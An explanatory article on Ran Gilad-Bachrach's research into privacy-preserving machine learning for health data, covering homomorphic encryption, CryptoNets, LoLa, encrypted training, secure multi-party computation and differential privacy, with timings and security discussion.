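# Ran Gilad-Bachrach's research on privacy in machine learning

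## Why health data needs protection, and the tools available

Ran Gilad-Bachrach is a machine-learning researcher at Tel Aviv University. Since 2014 he and his co-authors have worked on ways to use sensitive data, above all health data, without showing it to whoever does the computing. According to Tel Aviv University's page *Prof. Ran Gilad-Bachrach*, he took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, led a machine-learning team at Intel, worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing and then at Microsoft Research, and joined Tel Aviv's biomedical engineering department in 2019. He runs the Machine Learning for Health and Well-Being lab, MLwell, there. A second Tel Aviv University page describes the lab's vision as personalized medicine for everyone everywhere, under conditions that include respect for privacy and an affordable price. Protecting privacy can make that price harder to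 achieve, because computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing and the extra machine time costs money.

Most of Gilad-Bachrach's privacy research dates from his years at Microsoft. His dblp bibliography, last updated in May 2024, lists privacy papers from 2014 to 2019 and none after that, and searches under his name found no later paper or interview on the subject. He did give a talk, listed by the Technion as *Privacy and Machine Learning*, on a Thursday 9 September, probably in 2021. In his Microsoft profile, he describes himself as a visiting researcher there and includes the company's Private AI project in his work.

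### The hospital, the provider and the patients

Medicine depends on patients trusting the people who treat them, and a leak damages that trust. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) calls for strong privacy guarantees for this reason, and because someone could sell the data, hold it to ransom or use it to discriminate. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, also puts health information in a special category with strict confidentiality rules. Lamarr Institute's *Little Is Enough* explains that hospitals therefore cannot simply pool their records, even though a single hospital often has too few or too similar patients to train a good model.

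Two of Gilad-Bachrach's papers, *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) and *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), use the example of a hypothetical hospital that wants a cloud service to predict how likely a patient is to be readmitted soon. But regulations forbid the hospital to reveal the patient's file.

A hospital could avoid sending patient data to a provider by running a copy of the provider's trained model on its own computers, but providers have reasons not to share one. A cloud service lets the model's owner charge for every prediction, as Xie and colleagues point out, and a customer with a copy could stop paying. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2019) describes a medical institution that has trained a network on its patients' X-rays. The institution wants others to use the model but regards it as intellectual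 property and will not hand it over.

So the hospital needs to hide the record it is asking about, and the provider may need to hide the model. The patients whose records were used to train the model also need protection, though they take no part in the transaction, because a trained model can retain traces of their records. In a membership attack, someone with access to the model works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the training data. A tool that protects the hospital's query, the model or the training data may not protect the other two.

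### Arithmetic on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption (HE) protects the record in the query. The hospital encrypts the record and sends the ciphertext to the provider. The provider runs its model on the ciphertext and sends back an encrypted prediction, which only the hospital can read because only it has the secret key.

Xie and colleagues state what such a scheme must do. Nobody without the key can feasibly recover a message *m* from its encryption E(*m*), and decryption D undoes encryption. There are also two operations on ciphertexts, ⊕ and ⊗, which work without the secret key and satisfy

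D(E(*m*₁) ⊕ E(*m*₂)) = *m*₁ + *m*₂

D(E(*m*₁) ⊗ E(*m*₂)) = *m*₁ × *m*₂

Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues use the integers modulo 7 to illustrate how a mapping can preserve addition and multiplication. The mapping replaces each whole number with its remainder on division by 7, so 12 becomes 5 and 18 becomes 4. The original numbers add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 2, and their remainders add up to 9, which also leaves 2. The products agree as well, since 12 × 18 = 216 and 5 × 4 = 20 both leave 6. The mapping provides no secrecy, because it has no key, anyone can apply it, and the remainder reveals partial information about the original number. The hospital also could not recover its number, since 5, 12 and 19 all become 5.

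The provider can directly compute only polynomials, the functions built from additions and multiplications. It has no ready operation for taking the larger of two encrypted numbers or for computing an exponential, and ordinary neural networks use both. In principle, encrypting single bits removes this limit, as Craig Gentry did in 2009 in the first *fully* homomorphic scheme. Addition modulo 2 is then the logical operation XOR, multiplication is AND, and every computation reduces to those two. But a separate ciphertext for every bit makes even modest calculations enormous, so practical systems encrypt whole numbers and accept the restriction to polynomials.

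The other restriction comes from noise, a small random error that encryption adds to every message for security. *Manual for Using Homomorphic Encryption for Bioinformatics* (Dowlin, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme that first multiplies the message by a large constant. Decryption divides by the constant and rounds, which removes the noise if it is still small.

A simplified version, again with no key and so no secrecy, shows how this fails. With a constant of 100, 3 could be written as 304 and 2 as 203, with errors of 4 and 3. Their sum is 507, which rounds to 5, and the errors add up to 7. Their product, divided by 100 to restore the scale, is about 617. That still rounds to 6, but the error is now 17, because multiplication scales each number's error by the other number. Multiplying the result by an encoded 1, say 103, and rescaling gives about 636. Repeating that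 step gives about 655, which rounds to 7 instead of the correct 6.

In the real scheme, messages are polynomials with a thousand or more coefficients, and the noise grows much faster. Most of the growth comes from chained multiplications, where each takes the previous result as its input. Computing many products separately and then summing them adds comparatively little noise. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext and lowers its noise, but it is slow. A *leveled* scheme avoids bootstrapping by having the user work out beforehand how many successive multiplications the computation needs and choose parameters that allow that many.

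Tolerating more noise makes computation slower, because the scheme needs a larger modulus (the range in which the ciphertext's coefficients lie), and a larger modulus requires longer polynomials for security. Dowlin and colleagues timed a single multiplication on one thread of a 2 GHz machine at 92 milliseconds with polynomials of 1,024 terms and at 291 milliseconds with 4,096. A leveled scheme is also inflexible, because the old parameters may no longer be sufficient if the provider later adopts a model with a longer chain of multiplications.

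### A manual for genomic data

Genomes stored in a cloud are exposed to subpoenas, theft and dishonest insiders. Dowlin and colleagues wrote their manual for bioinformaticians with these risks in mind. The manual, published as a Microsoft report in 2015 and in a journal in 2017, explains how to use SEAL, a free homomorphic encryption (HE) library from Microsoft Research. The setting they consider practical has a single data owner, such as a hospital. The hospital publishes an encryption key, doctors, patients and laboratory technicians upload data encrypted with it, and the hospital decides who may see which results.

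Much of the manual explains how to encode data, because SEAL encrypts polynomials, while biologists work with counts, measurements and strings of DNA. One encoding writes a whole number in base 3 with the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that 25 becomes *X*³ − *X* + 1, which equals 25 at *X* = 3. Another packs many integers into one ciphertext, so that a single operation acts on all of them. The library also includes a tool that simulates the noise of a planned computation and picks the parameters, a job the manual describes as "surprisingly difficult". Earlier HE programs, which experts had tuned by hand, had already computed standard genetic statistics such as allele frequencies and tests of whether a gene variant is associated with a disease.

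Their worked medical example is a screening test for diabetes, which other researchers had derived from more than 1,000 Egyptian patients and checked on more than 1,000 Americans. It begins with a weighted sum:

*x* = −10.0382 + 0.0331 · age + 0.0308 · glucose + 0.2500 · hours since eating + 0.5620 (if female) + 0.0346 · BMI

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) then turns *x* into a probability, and anything above 20 percent suggests undiagnosed diabetes. The weighted sum is easy under encryption. The sigmoid is not a polynomial, so the manual substitutes the first terms of its Taylor series:

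1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48 + *x*⁵/480 − 17*x*⁷/80640

The sample patient is a 42-year-old woman with a BMI of 20.2 and a glucose level of 115 mg/dl eight hours after eating. Her *x* is about −1.85. The true formula gives a risk of 13.6 percent and the polynomial gives 14.0 percent, which is close enough for screening. For a healthier patient with *x* = −4, however, the true risk is 1.8 percent and the polynomial gives 215 percent.

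Dowlin and colleagues write that the quality of the result depends hugely on the value of *x*, and that computing the seventh power needs much larger parameters than those in their sample code. One of their remedies is to return *x* itself. The hospital loses nothing, since it can apply the sigmoid after decryption or just check whether *x* exceeds −1.39, which corresponds to the 20 percent threshold.

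The example also shows that HE does little to protect the model. The sum has five weights and a constant, so a customer who sends six well-chosen queries and decrypts the answers can solve for all six numbers. Returning the exact probability instead of the sum would reveal just as much. The same attack is harder on a large neural network, but not because of the encryption.

Other researchers have continued the genomic work with HE. *Privacy-preserving biological age prediction over federated human methylation data* applies HE to chemical marks on DNA that track aging, after an earlier encrypted method for the same model proved impractical for large data sets.

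### Four other tools

**Secure multi-party computation (MPC)** hides each party's input from the other parties. One common method splits numbers into shares. To share the number 12 between two servers, the hospital draws a random number *r* and gives *r* to one server and 12 − *r* to the other, using arithmetic modulo some large number so that either share alone looks random. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, so the main burden is communication instead of noise. This assumes that the two servers do not combine their shares. The more efficient protocols also assume semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but try to learn from what they see. Protecting against malicious parties, who may also break the rules, takes more computation and communication. If the provider is one of the parties, MPC can hide the model's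 weights from the hospital and the record from the provider.

A hardware enclave, such as Intel's SGX, is a protected area of a processor. The record arrives encrypted, and the processor decrypts it inside the enclave. An ordinary program then runs on it there, where the cloud company that operates the machine can't see it. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but the hospital has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the cloud company.

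In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together, each computing updates from its own records and sending only those, so the raw data never leave the hospital. Pooling the records instead concentrates the privacy risk at a single site, as Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*. Used alone, federated learning relies on nobody who receives the updates trying to reconstruct patients' data from them. Recent systems no longer rely on that. MetisFL, the system in *A federated learning architecture for secure and private neuroimaging analysis*, encrypts what the sites send, combines it under homomorphic encryption, and separately limits what the finished model can leak to a "curious" member of the group.

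That last leak is the business of differential privacy (DP), which protects the people in a data set from whoever sees the published result. A randomized procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105. The guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and any amount of outside knowledge. The usual form, though, requires someone trustworthy to hold the raw data and add the randomness.

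Differential privacy does not help with the hospital's query, because the prediction uses a single record, which the provider would see in full. Xie and colleagues set it aside for this reason. Adding randomness to the answer would not help either. Differential privacy requires that swapping one record for another barely change the output, so every patient would get nearly the same prediction.

### Which tool is the most secure

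Brutzkus and colleagues rank HE above MPC and enclaves for private predictions because, they argue, the other two need additional assumptions and therefore protect the data less well. HE relies on the hardness of a mathematical problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. For enclaves, they could cite two attacks from 2018 that exploit speculative execution, in which the processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. One of these attacks extracted secrets from SGX. Brutzkus and colleagues grant that MPC and enclaves are faster than HE.

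The case against enclaves is solid, but the case against MPC is weaker because MPC is a family of protocols whose extra assumptions vary. If the hospital is one of the two parties, for example, it need not worry about two outside servers colluding. The ranking also concerns only whether the party doing the computing can read the data. With plain HE, the hospital cannot check that the provider ran the model it promised, so when Xie and colleagues describe the results as guaranteed to be correct, they are assuming that the provider follows the protocol.

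Encryption schemes can also prove weaker than expected. Brutzkus and colleagues mention in a footnote that weaknesses were found in the one behind CryptoNets. That scheme was YASHE, which SEAL also used in the 2015 manual. They switched to the Brakerski/Fan-Vercauteren scheme for their own system, with parameters that a proposed industry standard rates at 128 bits of security, meaning that the best known attack would take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

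## Getting a prediction on an encrypted record

Xie and colleagues proved in 2014 that a provider can, in principle, run a neural network on encrypted data. A provider can compute polynomials on ciphertexts, and by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a polynomial can approximate any continuous function, including a neural network, as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. They reported no timings but explained that a high polynomial degree would make the method slow. Most layers of a network end in an activation function, a nonlinear step such as the sigmoid. If a polynomial of degree *d* replaces the activation in each of *l* layers, the whole network becomes a polynomial of degree *d*^*l*, so five layers of cubic polynomials give degree 243. To keep the degree down, they suggested training a shallow, wide network to imitate a deep one. They expected encrypted inference to suit cases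 where speed matters little, such as a dentist sending an X-ray of a tooth to a cloud classifier.

### CryptoNets from encryption to decryption

In 2016, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues turned the idea into a working system, CryptoNets. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The provider trains the network on unencrypted images, and encryption is used only when a client wants a prediction.

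The client first encrypts its images. CryptoNets uses one message for each pixel position, 784 in all, each with 4,096 slots that hold separate numbers. The first message contains the top-left pixel of up to 4,096 images, the next the neighbouring pixel of the same images, and so on. Adding or multiplying two messages acts on every slot at once, so the provider runs the network once and gets an answer for every image in the batch.

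The provider then evaluates the network on the 784 ciphertexts. It leaves its weights unencrypted because multiplying by them then takes less computation. The provider can compute weighted sums on ciphertexts, but an ordinary network also contains steps that are not polynomials, and CryptoNets has to change them.

The 2014 paper approximated the usual activation functions, while CryptoNets squares the input instead. Squaring takes one multiplication, and no nonlinear polynomial has a lower degree. The network learns its weights with the squares in place, so it has none of the approximation error that made the diabetes formula inaccurate for the healthier patient. The drawback is that training can easily become unstable in a network with many layers of squares, because the slope of *x*² grows without limit as *x* grows, while the slopes of the usual activations stay bounded.

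Many image networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of the image. The provider cannot compare encrypted numbers, so CryptoNets adds the values in the window instead. This crude substitute has some mathematical basis. For non-negative numbers, the *d*-th root of the sum of their *d*-th powers equals the plain sum when *d* = 1 and approaches the largest number as *d* grows. The sum differs from the average only by a constant factor, which the later weights can absorb, so the provider never has to divide.

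CryptoNets drops the trained network's final sigmoid at inference. The sigmoid increases with its input, so removing it doesn't change which of the ten digits has the highest score.

After these changes the provider can merge neighbouring linear steps, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. Brutzkus and colleagues describe the resulting network, which slides five 5 × 5 windows of weights over the image to get 845 numbers, squares them, combines them into 100 numbers, squares those, and combines them into ten scores. Because it squares twice, the whole network is a polynomial of degree 4 in the pixels.

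The provider returns the ten scores in encrypted form. The client decrypts them and takes the highest score for each image.

CryptoNets classified 99 percent of the test digits correctly. A batch took 250 seconds on a single PC, or about 59,000 predictions an hour when full. The client had to send 367.5 MB per batch, which is about 90 kilobytes per image in a full batch, compared with less than one kilobyte for an unencrypted image. A client with only one image has to send the same 367.5 MB and wait just as long. All the records in a batch must also share one encryption key, so in practice a full batch has to come from one data owner with many records, such as a hospital scoring its whole archive.

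### LoLa packs a layer into one message

CryptoNets is slow for a single image because every pixel and every hidden value has its own ciphertext. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xuanyuan, Vargas and Cummins (2021) report about 290,000 encrypted multiplications in one run. Brutzkus and colleagues designed LoLa (Low-Latency CryptoNets) to reduce that work by using each ciphertext's slots for different values of the same image.

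Most of the work in a neural network consists of dot products, which multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose the client encrypts the list (1, 2, 3, 4) in one message and the provider's weights are (5, 6, 7, 8). A single multiplication gives (5, 12, 21, 32). The provider still has to add these four numbers together, but they sit in different slots, and addition only combines numbers in the same slot. LoLa therefore uses rotation, an operation that shifts every number along by a chosen number of slots and brings those at the end round to the front. The provider rotates by one slot and adds, then rotates the result by two slots and adds again:

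(5, 12, 21, 32) + (32, 5, 12, 21) = (37, 17, 33, 53)

(37, 17, 33, 53) + (33, 53, 37, 17) = (70, 70, 70, 70)

Every slot now holds 70, which is the dot product. Doubling the length of the list adds one rotation. A list of 1,024 numbers therefore takes one multiplication and ten rotations, whereas CryptoNets would need 1,024 ciphertexts and 1,024 multiplications.

A layer with 100 outputs requires 100 dot products, and in this simple form, copies of each result fill a whole message. LoLa avoids much of this waste by changing the layout from layer to layer. For the digits, the client sends 25 messages, one for each position in the 5 × 5 window, and each message holds the pixels that fall at that position as the window moves across the image. After the first layer, the provider gathers all 845 results into one message and squares them with a single multiplication, where CryptoNets uses 845.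 The provider then places eight copies of the results side by side so each round of the next layer produces eight outputs.

On a virtual machine with eight processor cores, LoLa took 2.2 seconds for one image and the original CryptoNets took 205 seconds. Brutzkus and colleagues rewrote CryptoNets with a newer version of SEAL and better use of memory and the processor cores, which cut its time to 24.8 seconds. Better software therefore made prediction about 8 times faster, and the new layouts made it about 11 times faster again. All three programs had 98.95 percent accuracy. With a smaller network, LoLa took 0.29 seconds but had 96.92 percent accuracy.

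The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The network for these photographs has more than 500,000 parameters, compared with fewer than 90,000 in the digit network, and CryptoNets' method would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory to run it. LoLa ran it in 12 GB, but accuracy was 74.1 percent and one prediction took 730 seconds, 711 of them in a single layer.

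Xuanyuan and colleagues later reduced the number of rotations, the slowest operation, by multiplying along the diagonals of the weight matrix instead of row by row. Their method needed 122 rotations for the digit network, compared with an estimated 380 for LoLa. It took 2.7 seconds on one core of a desktop processor, nearly as fast as LoLa on eight cores.

### One record or a full batch

A client can work out when to choose LoLa over CryptoNets from the timings Brutzkus and colleagues report, although they do not do this calculation themselves. LoLa already keeps all eight cores busy, so it gains little from handling several records at once, and *k* records take about 2.2*k* seconds. CryptoNets takes 205 seconds for any number of records up to a full batch of 4,096. LoLa therefore finishes first when there are up to about 93 records, or up to about 11 when compared with the faster CryptoNets.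 LoLa would take two and a half hours to process a full batch.

These figures compare when the last answer arrives. LoLa returns its answers one by one, while CryptoNets returns them all at the end, so LoLa compares better on average wait. Its average wait is shorter for up to about 185 records against the original CryptoNets program and up to about 21 against the faster one. By either measure, LoLa suits a clinic that sees patients one at a time, and CryptoNets suits a hospital that scores its whole register overnight.

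### Encrypting features instead of images

Deep networks remained a problem for LoLa because each further layer adds noise and makes the numbers larger. To address this, Brutzkus and colleagues proposed using transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one task for another. The client runs a standard network, such as AlexNet, on its own computer without encryption to turn the image into features, which are numbers that describe what the image contains. The client encrypts only the features, and the provider applies its own small model to them.

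They tested this on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, with 20 training images and ten test images per class. AlexNet reduced each photograph to 4,096 features, which fit in one encrypted message, and the provider's model computed 101 weighted sums. The encrypted part took 0.16 seconds, and accuracy averaged 81.6 percent across the classes. The method is fast because the client does nearly all the work, so it doesn't help a client whose own computer is too weak to run AlexNet. It suits the X-ray institution, which has a small model to protect and customers who can run a standard network themselves.

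Brutzkus and colleagues write that this technique protects the privacy of the institution's model. It does keep the customer from receiving a copy. But if the provider returns the raw scores, the attack on the diabetes formula works here too, a possibility that the paper does not consider. A linear model with *d* features computes

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_*d* *x*_*d*

and has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 independent queries determine all of them. The customer can send a list of zeros to learn *b*, then a list with a single 1 in the first place to learn *b* + *w*₁, and so on. In the Caltech-101 system each query returns the scores for all the classes, so 4,097 queries would reveal the entire model. At 0.16 seconds each, they would take the provider's machine about 11 minutes.

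Encryption makes the attack harder to stop because the provider sees only ciphertexts. If it could see the queries, it would notice thousands of lists containing a single 1. It could still limit the number of queries per customer or charge enough to make the attack unprofitable. Returning only the winning class would reveal much less per query, but finding the winner requires comparing encrypted numbers, which HE does badly.

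CryptoNets' network is harder to solve exactly, because a general polynomial of degree 4 in 784 pixels has about 16 billion coefficients. The customer could still train an imitation on the scores it receives, because fewer than 90,000 parameters determine all those coefficients. Brutzkus and colleagues also mention earlier work by Sanyal and others arguing that the encryption settings leak information about the network's structure.

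### Larger networks and language models

Deep networks need bootstrapping, and for years this made HE alone very slow. *Flash* (Roh, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) cites a system that took more than an hour on an ordinary processor to classify one CIFAR-10 image with the 32-layer network ResNet-32. The Flash system uses HE for the weighted sums and secure two-party computation for the activations. Like CryptoNets, it retrains the network with a simple polynomial, *x*² + *x*. Flash takes about 34 seconds on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images with 200 classes, and the client and provider exchange 0.22 GB. It also hides the provider's weights from the client, but the client learns the network's architecture, and the system assumes that both sides are semi-honest.

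Graphics processors (GPUs) have since made HE alone practical for much larger models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of about 19 milliseconds for a single bootstrapping on a recent GPU. The researchers' software automatically divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs. They tested it on BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, and on Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion and can write text. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running the same Llama model with a program whose code is public.

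| Source | Network and input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and colleagues | LoLa, one handwritten digit | 8 processor cores | 2.2 s |
| Brutzkus and colleagues | LoLa, one CIFAR-10 photograph | 8 processor cores | 730 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base, one text | one A100 GPU | 24.6 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base, one text | eight H100 GPUs | 4.94 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 85.3 s |
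| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | one H100 GPU | 366.4 s |

The hardware differs too much for a fair comparison, but in 2026 one GPU can process an encrypted text of 128 tokens with a model of 8 billion parameters in less time than the original CryptoNets needed for a digit. A token is a word or part of a word, so 128 tokens make roughly a hundred English words, and most patients' files are far longer. The Llama times also cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, the model has to produce one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. *Cachemir* (2026) handles this stage by reusing encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens. Its comparison with rival systems is partly theoretical, because it calculates their times from the number of operations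 they need.

Fan and colleagues also return to the 2014 approach for language models. These models were trained with the usual activations, and retraining one with squares would be expensive and might ruin it. The researchers therefore replace each function that is hard to compute on encrypted data with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range, which they estimate by running the model on sample texts. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, and a few unusually large values inside the model can widen the range a great deal. The researchers spread those values out beforehand, add safety margins and check for values outside the range. They acknowledge that sample texts cannot guarantee that the values produced by every future input will stay within the range.

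Their system protects the client's text from a semi-honest server but does not try to protect the model's weights. This hardly matters for Llama, since anyone can download it. However, a hospital with a suitable GPU could also download Llama and run it without encryption, far faster. The encrypted version helps clients that lack such a GPU or need a model its provider will not release.

### How secure the encryption is now

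Brakerski/Fan-Vercauteren (BFV), which LoLa uses instead of CryptoNets' weaker scheme, and CKKS, the scheme in the language-model systems, both rely on a problem called Ring Learning with Errors, or Ring-LWE. Roh and colleagues give the form of a BFV ciphertext when the client encrypts with its secret key. It is a pair of polynomials:

*c*₀ = −(*a* · *s* + *e*) + Δ · *m*

*c*₁ = *a*

Here *m* is the message, Δ is the large constant, *s* is the secret key, *a* is a random polynomial and *e* is the small noise. The client computes *c*₀ + *c*₁ · *s*, which leaves Δ · *m* − *e*, then divides by Δ and rounds to recover *m*. An attacker knows *a* but cannot remove *a* · *s* without the key, and the noise prevents the attacker from finding *s* by ordinary algebra.

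In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of this problem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, its running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the degree of the polynomials. This is far slower than exponential growth. When *n* grows 256-fold, from 256 to 65,536, *n*^(log₂ *n*) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶, so the exponent only quadruples. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes. CIRG mentions separate, slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers, which build on a result from OpenAI.

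CIRG examined the new American encryption standards, which use a related problem with *n* fixed at 256, and found that the quantum attack would require vastly more computing resources than older attacks that are themselves far out of reach. It gave no estimate for HE, where *n* is much larger: 16,384 in LoLa's CIFAR-10 test and 65,536 in *Cachemir*. The attack's advantage grows with *n*, so the attack is a greater concern for HE than for the standards. That does not mean anyone can break HE, because the formula omits constant factors, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the size of the modulus and of the noise also strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. Still, the claim by Brutzkus and colleagues that no efficient quantum algorithm is known for the problem behind HE is less reassuring than it was in 2019. Medical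 records stay sensitive for decades, and someone could store a ciphertext now and decrypt it when attacks improve.

In a further announcement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether HE is affected. They said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices, the family of problems to which Ring-LWE belongs, and that the new American standards do not have them. Some of those standards also depend on lattices, so this is mildly good news for HE.

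## Training a model on private data

CryptoNets uses encryption only after training is over. In the 2016 paper, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues explain why they did not train on encrypted data. A provider could in principle train a network of squares and weighted sums on ciphertexts, since training also consists of additions and multiplications. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the multiplications form one very long chain. Data scientists also could not do their normal work on ciphertexts, such as looking through the data, correcting wrong labels, adding features and adjusting a network that learns badly.

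### Logistic regression under encryption

In *Logistic regression over encrypted data from fully homomorphic encryption*, Chen, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2018) trained a model entirely under encryption, though it was far simpler than a neural network. Their task came from the 2017 round of iDASH, a yearly competition in computing on protected genomic data. In it, a data owner encrypts its patient records and stores them in a cloud it does not trust, and the cloud trains a model that only the owner can decrypt. The data covered 1,579 people and recorded 18 yes-or-no genetic markers for each, along with whether the person had cancer.

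Logistic regression has the same form as the diabetes test, a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid σ, and training finds the weights. If *X* is the table of records, with one row per person, and *y* lists the true answers, each step of gradient descent replaces the weights *w* with

*w* − α · *X*ᵀ(σ(*Xw*) − *y*)

The cloud predicts an answer for every person, subtracts the true answer to get the error, and adjusts each weight to reduce the errors of the people who have that marker. The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment.

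Each training step more than triples the degree of the calculation when a cubic polynomial replaces the sigmoid. CryptoNets' digit network has degree 4, while 36 steps of this training exceed degree 10¹⁷. A leveled scheme would need enormous parameters for that many steps, so Chen and colleagues used bootstrapping, which they implemented in SEAL for the first time. Bootstrapping lets the cloud run any number of steps and resume training when new records arrive, without decrypting anything.

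Like the noise, the numbers grow during the computation. In this system SEAL encrypts whole numbers from a range of about two million, so the program stores each fraction as a whole number of 127ths. One half becomes roughly 64, and multiplying four halves gives 64⁴, almost 17 million, which is outside the range. An ordinary program would divide by 127 after each multiplication and round. Rounding encrypted numbers requires a polynomial of very high degree, which creates so much noise that the cloud has to bootstrap afterwards anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore merged rounding and bootstrapping into one operation.

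They also chose a better substitute for the sigmoid than the 2015 manual's Taylor polynomial. Their cubic, 0.5 + 0.197*x* − 0.004*x*³, minimizes the largest error for inputs between −5 and 5. For the healthier diabetes patient, whose true risk is 1.8 percent, it gives −3 percent instead of 215 percent. It is slightly worse for the original patient, giving 16 percent instead of 13.6 percent.

A second version of the training, called 1-bit gradient descent, uses only the sign of each weight's correction. The cloud moves the weight up or down by a fixed amount and carries the remainder over to the next step. This needs less rounding because multiplying by a sign never makes a number larger. This version also replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, which is accurate enough when only the sign matters.

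Chen and colleagues tested both versions on the cancer data and on 1,500 handwritten 3s and 8s, each reduced to 196 features. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For the cancer data, AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with cancer a higher score than one without it.

| Data | Version | Steps | Training time | AUC, encrypted | AUC, unencrypted |
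|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cubic | 36 | 115.3 hours | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Cancer | 1-bit | 36 | 14.9 hours | 0.668 | 0.690 |
| Digits | Cubic | 10 | 48.8 hours | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Digits | 1-bit | 10 | 27.1 hours | 0.974 | 0.978 |

Encryption reduced accuracy only slightly. The cancer model is an equally weak predictor with or without it. Training takes less than a second on unencrypted data, so the fastest encrypted run was more than 50,000 times slower, although it used only one processor thread. The encryption parameters gave about 100 bits of security, compared with 128 for LoLa.

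Chen and colleagues write that training time grows in proportion to the number of records, features and steps. In their results, it grew more slowly than that. The digit data contain about ten times as many values as the cancer data, but one step of the cubic version took 4.9 hours on the digit data and 3.2 hours on the cancer data. The cloud evaluates the cubic, which is slow to compute, once per record, regardless of how many features the record has.

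Bootstrapping was probably unnecessary for a task this small. *Semi-Parallel logistic regression for GWAS on encrypted data* cites a method that trained on encrypted data of the same size, 1,579 records with 18 features, in about 3.6 minutes. Chen and colleagues object that such fast methods either require very few features or allow very few steps. These limits matter much more to an owner who wants to keep updating a model than to one who trains it once.

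Their method does not let the cloud inspect the data or the training. The owner can clean its records before encrypting them, but the cloud cannot see how the error changes during training, so it cannot tell whether the learning rate is badly chosen or when to stop.

### Several institutions train one network

The encrypted training above suits a single data owner. If several hospitals encrypted their records with one key, whoever held the secret key could read them all. In *Private Collaborative Neural Network Learning* (2017), Chase, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues designed a protocol that combines MPC with differential privacy, for institutions that for legal, ethical or competitive reasons cannot pool their data.

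Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such combinations, place the protocol among those in which institutions compute on their own records and MPC supplies the noise. A round of training in this design has five steps:

1. Each institution starts with the same copy of the network. For every one of its records it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
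2. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No single record can now have a large effect.
3. It combines its clipped gradients and splits the result into random shares, which it sends to different servers.
4. The servers add up the shares from all the institutions. They also draw random noise together, in such a way that none of them knows its value, and add it to the total.
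5. They reveal only the noisy total, and every institution uses it to update its copy of the network.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides each hospital's gradient, while differential privacy limits what the noisy gradient totals, and the network trained on them, reveal about any one record. If there were only two hospitals, MPC alone would not hide their gradients from each other, because each could subtract its own from the exact total.

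The institutions could add the noise themselves, which is simpler but requires more noise. If each of 100 institutions adds enough to protect its own update, the combined noise is ten times as large as the noise from one institution. Each could instead add a smaller share, so that the shares together provide just enough. But institutions that collude can subtract their own shares, so everyone has to add extra in case that happens. Capano and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST with 100 participants. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

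| Who adds the noise | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted party that trains on the pooled data | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Servers, jointly under MPC | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Participants in parts, safe if half collude | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Participants in parts, safe if all but one collude | 15.2% | 72.7% |
| Each participant, enough to protect itself | 39.6% | 69.6% |

These measurements are of the general designs, not Chase and colleagues' own program, but they strongly support drawing the noise under MPC.

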